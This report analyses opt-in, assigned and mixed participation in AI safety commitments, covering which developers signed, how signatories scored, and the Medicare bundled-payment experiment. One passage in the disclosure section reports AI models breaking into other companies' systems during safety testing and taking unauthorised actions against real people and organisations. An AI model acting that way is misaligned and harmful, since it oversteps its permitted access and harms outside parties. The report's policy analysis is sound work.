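# Opt-in versus assigned participation in AI safety commitments

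## What do opt-in, assigned and mixed participation mean?

An AI safety commitment is a company's promise or legal duty to take stated precautions in developing AI, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious incidents to a government. The precautions, together with a written or understood rule about who has to take them, make up a safety regime. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Because these companies are few and compete with one another, even one staying out of a regime can matter a good deal.

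Participation is *opt-in* when a regime binds only the firms or people who have chosen to join. It is *assigned* when a regulator, a legal threshold or a lottery determines whom the regime binds, and those selected cannot refuse. A *mixed scheme* either binds some participants, exempts others and lets the rest choose whether to join, or binds everyone but lets them choose how to comply. *Take-up* is the share of those offered the choice to join who do so.

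The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an opt-in list of controls and audits that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is assigned because, since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). The European Union's AI Act is mixed because it places duties on providers of general-purpose models but lets each provider choose whether to meet them by following a code of practice. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign the code.

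Opt-in and assigned participation are harder to separate in practice than these definitions imply. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government would vet the most advanced models for national security risks, for up to a month before their release, and Newsday reported that developers' participation would be voluntary. The same month, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model for review would presumably have considered that. The review is still opt-in, because the order does not bind a company that stays out, but any account of why companies joined should include the possible consequences of staying out.

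A commitment's content does not determine who must follow it. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, published a primer on "if-then commitments", which state that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. A developer can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it on unwilling developers.

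### Signing, complying and changing behaviour

Signatures are public, so anyone can count them. Compliance, or doing what the text requires, is harder to verify because outsiders often have only the company's own publications to judge it by. A change in behaviour is harder still to establish, because that means comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the regime, which nobody can observe.

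Signing a commitment, complying with it and changing behavior because of it don't always go together. Suppose a developer already pays outside experts to attack its models before release, which is called red-teaming. If it signs a promise to do red-teaming, it complies without changing anything. Another developer might sign, start from nothing and get halfway. It has broken its promise, yet its behavior has changed more than the first developer's. A developer can also change without signing. Wildeford's February 2025 essay, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how this can happen through the courts, which look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A precaution that signatories make common can therefore become the standard for companies that never promised anything.

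In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues encountered the same distinctions when they scored the companies that gave voluntary commitments to the US government from 2023 on. They point out that a company can decline to take part, say that it takes part but do nothing, carry out some of the measures, or carry them out in a way that outsiders cannot check. Their scores are based on documents that the companies released, so a zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence of compliance. A company that complied without disclosing it would also score zero. A high score does not show that the commitments had any effect, since the company could have had the same practices anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report some months after signing, in part to clarify whether they did anything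 that they would not have done otherwise.

Assigned participation removes the signing step from this sequence, but the rest of the problem remains. For example, a law that requires developers to publish a safety framework changes little at a company that had already published one, even if the company complies fully.

### Reasons for optional regimes

An optional regime is easier to introduce than a compulsory one. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021), a study of American hospitals, observes that industry lobbies have less reason to fight a programme that members join only if they benefit, and that such programmes also suit people who dislike government mandates on principle. An optional regime can also be quicker to set up. When the Biden administration announced the first promises from seven AI companies in July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from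 Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a critical step to take while an executive order and bipartisan legislation were still to come. Tam, writing more than three years later, lists several bipartisan proposals in Congress for compulsory audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations, none of which had become law.

Wang and colleagues put flexibility first among their reasons for voluntary measures. Under a voluntary measure, companies can try different ways of meeting the same aim, pursue goals other than keeping their legal risk low, and follow one approach across countries whose laws differ. Developers have made a related complaint about mandatory rules from many jurisdictions at once. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". The president had a version of the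 same worry. Newsday reported that he had put off an earlier signing ceremony because he thought a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

Another reason for starting with voluntary commitments is the hope of learning which tests work before legislating. The tests behind an if-then commitment are new and hard to get right. The ideal experiment would ask determined people without expertise to produce a weapon with a model's help, and compare them with a group that had no access to the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use rougher substitutes, such as quizzing the model on biology or having volunteers do laboratory work with a harmless stand-in. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats voluntary adoption as a way for companies to try several substitutes, find out which are practical, and build some agreement before a regulator fixes one in law. Wildeford cites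 aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted technical standards through their industry associations and those standards later became a foundation for federal rules. He warns against the opposite order with the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that an environmental law might be expected to help. The 2026 accord also allows for later legislation. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

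This last argument is a good one, but it depends on what one hopes to learn. A few willing companies are enough to show whether a test works or how long an audit takes, but they are a poor sample for estimating what the rule would cost or achieve at the companies that declined.

### Reasons for compulsory regimes

The simplest argument for compulsion is that a law with a threshold applies to every company above it, including those that would not have opted in. The September 2026 accord covered only the companies whose leaders signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, including the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD. Calculating the take-up rate from these six signatures would also require knowing how many companies were invited to sign. Wang and colleagues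 add that some precautions require many firms to act together, for instance along a supply chain, and that voluntary measures are less likely to achieve this.

Developers who ask for mandatory rules also talk about competing on equal terms. Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better if none did. If every developer keeps strong safety practices, they all gain from lower risk and from public trust. But a developer that drops them moves faster, spends less and may take customers from rivals that keep them, and a developer that keeps them falls behind if its rivals don't. Each developer therefore has an incentive to cut corners whatever the others do. A promise doesn't remove that incentive, because the company can take the promise back, but a law does if its penalty is larger than the advantage of cutting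 corners.

Critics complain that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce because companies can easily withdraw them and often nobody checks whether they are kept. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often lack any mechanism for monitoring. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had nothing against the contents of a later international declaration endorsed by several governments and AI companies, but he told Global News that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

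Wildeford gives another reason, this one against waiting to learn before legislating. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Learning this way requires that people survive the failure and have time to act on it. If an AI system could do harm on a global scale, or if capabilities advance faster than promises can become law, the law may come too late. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely one thinks such harm is, and people who agree on the rest of the argument disagree about that.

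Some developers use both sets of reasons at once. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for binding requirements on the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, with independent verification instead of rules that those laboratories write for themselves. He also proposed that the laboratories start on voluntary standards immediately, with or without government support, partly so that the experience could inform the later law. He was therefore proposing opt-in participation until the law takes effect and assigned participation after that.

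NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* pointed out, though, that this was a reversal for OpenAI, which had resisted calls for regulation. It also reported that critics close to the White House say the big companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's proposal would exempt startups and small developers, but this answers only part of the criticism, because a company just short of the frontier would face the new costs as it became a serious rival. In any case, a developer's preference for opt-in or assigned participation is weak evidence of which would reduce harm more.

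### Selection on levels and selection on slopes

Most of the reasons above depend on an assumption about who would volunteer. The case for compulsion is strong if reckless companies would stay out, but much weaker if the companies with the most to improve would join. Economists have terms for these patterns, which Einav and colleagues define precisely in their study of hospitals.

The setting is Medicare, the US public health insurer for the elderly and the disabled. For hip and knee replacements, Medicare introduced a programme that set one fixed price for the operation and the care that followed, in place of separate payments for each service. Write *b* for the fixed price and *λ* for the average bill that a hospital's patients would run up under the old system. Write *e* for the amount by which the hospital could cut that bill if it tried, and *φ* for what the trying would cost it. Subtract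 the hospital's profit under the old system from its profit under the new one, in the model that Einav and colleagues use, and the hospital gains from joining when

(*b* − *λ*) + (*e* − *φ*) > 0.

A hospital whose bills were already well below the fixed price has a large *b* − *λ*. It can join, change nothing and collect the difference. This is *selection on levels*, which means joining because one already meets the standard, or would be paid for meeting it, without changing behaviour. A hospital that can cut its bills a lot, or at low cost, has a large *e* − *φ*, and may find it worth joining even if its bills start out high. This is *selection on slopes*, which means joining because the regime would change one's behaviour more, or at lower cost, than it would change others'. A hospital's decision can involve both.

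The economic argument for letting participants choose rests on selection on slopes. A regulator usually doesn't know which firms could improve most cheaply. The firms have a better idea, and if the terms are right, those are the firms that will opt in. Selection on levels undermines this sorting. In the hospital case, the government pays hospitals and gets no change in return.

The analogy to AI is loose. Medicare paid in dollars, whereas a developer that signs a safety commitment can expect at most some goodwill, influence over later rules, or relief from political pressure. But the same two motives apply. A company may sign because it already does what the commitment describes and can gain goodwill with little extra effort, or because the regime offers help, or protection from competitors, for changes it would otherwise have found too expensive.

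The *average effect* of a regime is the mean change it would cause across everyone it could cover. The *effect on joiners* is the mean change it causes among those who choose to join. The two are equal under universal assignment, but either can be much larger than the other under opt-in participation.

### An example with ten developers

Suppose there are ten developers, and the harm each causes can be measured in a common unit. The numbers here are invented. Four developers are careful and cause 2 units of harm each, which the regime would cut by 0.5. Four are middling and cause 5 each, which the regime would cut by 2. Two are careless and cause 10 each, which the regime would cut by 6. Compliance costs each participant the equivalent of 1 unit for audits, paperwork and staff.

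If all ten developers are assigned to participate, harm falls by 0.5 for each of the four careful developers, 2 for each of the four middling ones and 6 for each of the two careless ones, for a total of 2 + 8 + 12 = 22. Subtracting the cost of 10 leaves a net gain of 12. The average reduction in harm is 2.2 per developer.

Now make the regime optional. The table sets universal assignment beside two of the groups that might come forward.

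| Who takes part | Cut in harm | Cost | Net gain | Mean harm per participant afterwards | Mean harm per non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, by assignment | 22 | 10 | 12 | 2.6 | none left out |
| The four careful developers | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| The four middling and two careless developers | 20 | 6 | 14 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If only the careful developers join, harm falls by 2 at a cost of 4, and everyone would have been better off without the regime. The regime would still look very successful, because signatories cause 1.5 units of harm each while the rest cause 6.7 on average, a gap of 5.2. The regime accounts for only 0.5 of that gap, since the careful developers caused just 2 units each before joining, when the rest already averaged 6.7.

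If the middling and careless developers join and the careful ones stay out, harm falls by 20 at a cost of 6. The net gain of 14 is larger than under universal assignment, because it avoids a cost of 4 for reducing the careful developers' harm by only 2. Signatories still cause harm of 3.3 each, against 2 for the developers who stayed out, so comparing the two groups this time makes the regime look worse than it is.

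In both cases, the effect on developers who join is a poor guide to the average effect. Compelling all ten developers to take part would remove 22 units of harm. Multiplying the first case's cut of 0.5 per signatory by ten gives only 5, which is less than the cost of 10 and wrongly suggests that compulsion would be a mistake. Doing the same with the other case's cut of 3.3 per signatory gives 33, which is too high.

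Commitments with identical wording can attract different developers, depending on what they gain by joining. Suppose that joining costs 1 and that customers pay a premium worth 1.5 to any signatory whose harm is 2 or less. A careful developer earns the premium and comes out ahead. A middling developer would reduce its harm only to 3 and a careless one only to 4, so neither would earn the premium and both stay out. This is called selection on levels. Suppose instead that there is no premium, but that courts make each developer pay for 60 per cent of the harm it causes. Joining then saves a careful developer 0.3, a middling one 1.2 and a careless one 3.6. Because joining still costs 1, the careful developer stays out and the other two join, which is called selection on slopes.

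The optional regime's advantage is also fragile, since at best it beats universal assignment by only 2. If one careless developer stays out, the net gain falls from 14 to 9, below the 12 from assigning everybody. Each middling developer that stays out lowers it by only 1, so the two regimes are equal if two of them do. If the compliance cost were 0.4 per participant instead of 1, even the careful developers would be worth including, and universal assignment would do at least as well as any group of volunteers. The arithmetic also assumes that one developer's decision doesn't affect how the others behave, which is doubtful among competitors.

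So neither form is better in general. Einav and colleagues similarly write that whether optional programmes are socially desirable "depends critically on the nature and extent of selection". We can work out which form is better for the ten invented developers because the table gives each one's starting point and response. But a regulator choosing between the forms would have to find out, or guess, whether the developers with the most harm to cut are among those who would join.

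## Which developers have signed AI safety commitments, and which have not?

AI developers have signed or publicly supported five prominent sets of safety commitments since 2023. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are on all five lists. Google is missing from one list and Microsoft from another, and some companies with very capable models are on none.

Seven companies signed the Biden administration's White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made essentially the same eight promises: to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI for purposes such as cancer prevention. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.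 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk management, accountability and openness with outsiders.

The other three sets date from the last four months of 2026. Companies that signed the White House accord in September promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of what their models can do, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both. In November ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting President Macron hosted. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. In December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, ten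 statements such as "technical power confers no right to govern".

| Commitments | Companies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Apple, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, which all signed later |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Apple, which signed later; xAI |
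| White House, July 2024 | Apple | xAI, Mistral AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |
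| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI (as supporters) | Meta, xAI |

The September 2023 company names come from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Wang and colleagues list the companies for the other two rounds and for Seoul. The Paris Call list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Turkish by Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) names the same ten companies and six countries, but Global News also counts Japan among the governments.

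Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the principles but that none formally signed. According to its royal sources, the companies' drafting work and attendance at the launch were voluntary support. Freedom Bunker is an obscure website, but its version fits the launch announcement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which has no list of signatories. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also reports only that the companies helped to develop the principles. It therefore seems safer to call the companies supporters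 than signatories.

### Refusals and missing invitations

A company may be missing from a list of signatories because it refused, because nobody asked it, or because the commitment had little to do with its business. People outside the negotiations usually can't tell which. This matters when calculating take-up, because companies that never had the choice to sign should be left out.

The best-documented case of companies left out is the voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026. In August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some others to discuss the terms, and the companies at the meeting agreed to them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the terms, and that a source told her only a handful of companies were in the room.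 The review apparently covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, had not declined to take part, but they were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Some people argued that this would hurt these companies, because customers might prefer a closed model with the government's approval.

The September accord is harder to interpret. Besides the heads of Microsoft and AMD, Hindustan Times names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives among those who came to the White House and did not sign. It gives no reasons, and their attendance does not establish that anyone asked them to sign. A competitor, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, pitched the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). AMD mainly sells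 chips, so a promise to monitor frontier models would require little of it. That explanation doesn't work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed commitments in 2023 and again in Seoul.

Google and Meta are the notable developers that have not signed the Paris Call. About 50 people joined the discussions, including the US Treasury Secretary, whose government did not sign either, so taking part did not oblige anyone to sign. The declaration is still open to new signatories, so the longer Google and Meta wait, the more their absence looks like a decision. Google has no general objection to such documents, since it signed the White House accord six weeks before the Paris Call, and the founder of its AI laboratory praised the Dumfries House Principles less than four weeks after it. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the White House accord.

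Almost no Chinese developers have signed. Zhipu signed in Seoul, but none of the lists includes Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Nolan describes their open-weight models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. They seem very unlikely to be invited to join the White House accord. They could in principle sign the Paris Call, although the Chinese government has not.

Companies that join explain their decision more readily than companies that don't. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the Dumfries House launch that people building the technology must make sure that safety sets the pace. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said he valued the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about human values. Companies prepare remarks like these for launches, and none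 of them shows whether signing required a company to change anything.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, perhaps came closest to arguing for staying out. Freedom Bunker reports that at the King's first meeting in September, he argued that each company is responsible for deploying its own systems safely and opposed a coordinated pause. Nvidia still signed the White House accord that month. Huang objected to companies slowing down together, which the accord did not require.

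### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers looked for proof in material the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

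Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For instance, it isn't obvious what a company has to do to have "advanced privacy".

The mean score was 53.3 per cent (54 in the abstract of the published version). OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). The table groups the scores by when each company signed and whether, at the end of 2024, it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

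| Signed | Forum members (%) | Other companies (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | none | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | none | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

The paper lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37 per cent each in its text, but at 47 and 40 per cent in its indicator-by-indicator table. The table above uses the higher figures because only those reproduce the means that Wang and colleagues report.

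Palantir's score also accounts for a discrepancy in the best-known result, the low average for protecting model weights. The average is 17 per cent in the abstract, with eleven companies at zero, and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The lower figure is right if Palantir met none of the three weight-security indicators, and the higher one if it met all three. With either figure, companies scored lower on this commitment than on the other seven, although the White House had called the weights the most essential part of an AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators.

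All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. There was evidence of only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only two to red-team for every kind of risk in the commitments. None of the sixteen got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

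### Three explanations for the early signatories' lead

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be selection on levels. They thought the July companies' extra time to publish documents was unlikely to matter much, because both groups had more than 15 months. Apple is a separate case because it had only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

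Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are members of the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it that month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members average 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July signatory that was not a member, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group, so there is no sign of an advantage from signing early once the Forum's members are excluded. But one company is not enough to separate the effect of signing early from that of membership, and Inflection may have been unusually quiet. It was the only July signatory that did not answer when *MIT Technology Review* asked in 2024 what they had done.

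Membership may also raise a score directly. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a body whose members share information about risks, such as the Forum. But this indicator accounts for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

The scores are consistent with the idea that careful companies join early, but they can't test it, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. A company that was always careful and one that became careful after signing would look the same at the end of 2024. If caution decided who signs, the companies with the highest scores should also be on all the later lists. OpenAI and Anthropic are, but Google and Microsoft, third and fourth in the ranking, have each skipped a commitment that the other signed. xAI never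 signed the 2023 commitments but signed the 2026 accord. Caution might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but their main business is advanced AI models, and they have more to gain than Google or Microsoft from a reputation for safety.

Company size only partly explains which companies were invited first. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House described as four companies at the forefront of AI innovation. These four later founded the Forum, signed the commitments in July, and took the top four places in the ranking with an average of 78 per cent. The order of invitation therefore predicts the scores very well, but it did not follow company size. Anthropic was a young company, while Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, was last to sign and last in the ranking. The administration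 seems to have started with the companies that had the strongest models. Willingness also played a part, since the same four asked for a further meeting about cybersecurity. Officials may also have preferred companies already known for caution, in which case the order of invitation would partly reflect how careful the companies were.

**The commitments suit some businesses better than others.** A good deal of evidence supports this, starting with the text of the commitments. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company well behind the frontier could have signed that version without taking on any obligations. Wang and colleagues note that officials changed the wording for the September round to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

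The promises still suited some of the new signatories badly. Several of them mostly did not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights meant little to them. That promise suited Meta badly for a different reason. Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models, and it scored zero on keeping them secure. Averaging the published scores separately for the Forum's members and the other signatories shows where the gap arises.

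| Commitment | Six Forum members (%) | Ten other signatories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75 | 10 |
| Red-teaming | 67 | 17 |
| Sharing information about risks | 83 | 35 |
| Protecting model weights | 44 | 10 |
| Researching risks to society | 75 | 43 |
| Public reporting | 81 | 54 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 50 | 27 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100 | 88 |

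(The 10 per cent for model weights is entirely Palantir, and becomes zero on the stricter reading.)

The red-teaming result is what one would expect if the fit between a commitment and a company's work matters, since red-teaming is central for a company that trains frontier models and more marginal for one that builds business software. Marking AI-generated content has the smallest gap, partly because of how it was scored. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, but only eight make models that produce sound or images. The others passed automatically because they had nothing to mark. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the overall mean drops from 53 to 47 per cent.

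Fit does not explain the whole gap between the Forum's members and the other signatories. The gap is widest on paying outsiders to report flaws, which any company with an AI product can do. Salesforce had a reward programme for security flaws, but it got no credit because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The Seoul list also suggests that what a company builds affects which commitments it signs. All seven of the July 2023 signatories signed at Seoul, but only two of the eight from September did, Cohere and IBM, which both train their own language models. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were among the six that did not. It is unclear who was invited to Seoul, so this could again reflect the organisers' choices as much as the companies'.

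How a company earns its money explains who signed some documents but not others. In July 2026 Nvidia and other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a chip maker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model that runs on its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. That letter was lobbying, and the safety commitments don't divide the industry in the same way. Meta and Nvidia signed the letter, but they also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the White House accord. Microsoft and Hugging Face signed both the letter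 and the Paris Call.

One reason may be that signatories help write the commitments. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord, and the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles helped write them. A company that writes its own promise will presumably choose one it expects to keep, and its competitors can sign if the promise is easy for them to keep too. This also makes selection on levels likely.

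Whether a company signed seems to depend mainly on whether it was developing frontier models. Frontier companies received the early invitations, and the promises were relevant to their work. It is unknown whether the early signatories were also more careful to begin with.

### Disclosure, conduct and effect

Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company could lose points for keeping information secret. Developers have an obvious reason to withhold details of how they protect their model weights, since those details could help a thief. Companies may also be unable to reveal what they have told a government in confidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish evidence of compliance.

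Other points were very easy to earn. All sixteen companies got credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. All sixteen got another point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for a relevant step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

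Even a perfect measure of conduct would not be a measure of effect. The study has no scores from before July 2023. It also covers only signatories, so there is no comparison with companies such as xAI or Mistral AI that had not signed the White House commitments. If those companies had made the same disclosures over the same period, the commitments might have changed nothing. (Ways of isolating the effect of signing come in a later section.)

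The ranking is also out of date. It scores flagship models from 2024 and leaves out xAI, one of the six signatories of the 2026 accord. Wang and colleagues mention similar exercises, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators. These also almost always find wide differences between companies, but they too are limited by how little the companies reveal about their internal practices.

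Events in 2026 show why such a ranking is hard to read as a ranking of safety. Nolan reports that by August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the ranking, and Meta tied for fifth. The UK's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own cybersecurity tests, 17 by an Anthropic model and 2 by an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

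The high scorers build some of the most capable models, and outsiders know about several of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. A developer that tested or published less might have a cleaner record and a lower score, so the incidents alone don't show that the high scorers were less careful than their paperwork suggested.

The White House accord may be easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In December 2026, according to LaCasse, the administration's AI task force set dates for the accord's four promises. Signatories are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. An outsider who recorded what each of the six companies had in place before those dates would have a baseline for comparison,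 which the 2023 commitments lack.

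## What happened when a compulsory programme became optional?

Scores for companies that signed an AI commitment can't show how the companies that stayed out would have behaved under it. Most optional regimes have this gap, because a firm that declines never operates under the rules. Medicare's payment programme for hip and knee replacements is a rare exception. It required hospitals to take part for almost two years and then let many of them leave, so researchers could see what the hospitals that left had done while they were in it.

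### One price for each operation

Under its old fee-for-service system, Medicare paid each provider involved in a hip replacement separately. It paid the hospital for the stay, the surgeon for the operation, a nursing facility for any recovery there, and other providers for home visits or a rented wheelchair. A hospital that sent a patient to a nursing facility for three weeks paid none of the facility's bill.

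Bundled payment makes the hospital responsible for the total cost of an episode, meaning the operation and nearly all related care until 90 days after the patient goes home. Medicare sets one price per episode. Providers still send their bills, or claims, to Medicare as before, and at the end of the year Medicare compares them with the set price. If the price is $25,000, a hospital whose claims average $24,000 receives $1,000 per episode, and one whose claims average $26,000 owes $1,000 per episode. Medicare capped these gains and losses, and in the first year hospitals could not lose money. It paid bonuses only to hospitals that met a minimum quality standard, which more than nine in ten did.

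Medicare tried to set the price slightly below what it would have paid under the old system. It averaged the hospital's own past claims with those of its region and subtracted a discount. Regional claims made up a third of the average at first and were due to make up all of it in the last two years. A hospital that had always been cheaper than its neighbours therefore stood to gain more as the regional share rose.

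### A lottery, then a choice

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, randomly assigned metropolitan areas to a new payment method or the existing one. After some exclusions, 67 areas got the new method and 104 kept the old one. The programme began in April 2016 and was meant to last five years. Eligible hospitals in the 67 areas could not refuse, so any later difference between the two groups, beyond chance, was the effect of the programme.

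Compulsion was controversial from the start. Einav and colleagues recount that Tom Price, then a congressman, led a letter from 179 members of Congress calling compulsory participation unethical and unauthorised. Price then became health secretary and began to undo it. In December 2017 Medicare made participation voluntary for the remaining three years in 33 of the 67 areas. It chose the areas with the lowest past spending rather than drawing them by lottery. Each hospital there had one chance to opt in, and 73 of the 279 stayed. That take-up of 26 per cent is about normal for Medicare's voluntary payment schemes.

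Researchers now had claims from each of these hospitals from before the programme and from the compulsory period, as well as its decision to stay or leave. The 104 areas under the old system showed how claims would have changed without the programme. Researchers could therefore estimate each hospital's starting point and its response to the programme, whether or not it later left. Earlier studies of bundled payment had mostly followed small numbers of volunteers. Many reported large savings for the government, but they could not easily separate the effect of the payment from differences between hospitals that volunteered and those that didn't.

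Einav and colleagues found no sign that hospitals reduced their effort in 2017 because they expected to be let out of the programme. Its effects appeared almost immediately and then held steady.

### Savings during the compulsory period

Compulsory bundled payment reduced average claims by about $790 per episode, or 3 per cent. Most of the saving came from sending fewer patients to nursing facilities and similar institutions after surgery. The share sent there fell by 3.4 percentage points, from about 31 per cent. Readmissions and emergency visits did not measurably change. Complications did not measurably change in the main analysis either, although one alternative version of the analysis found a small increase.

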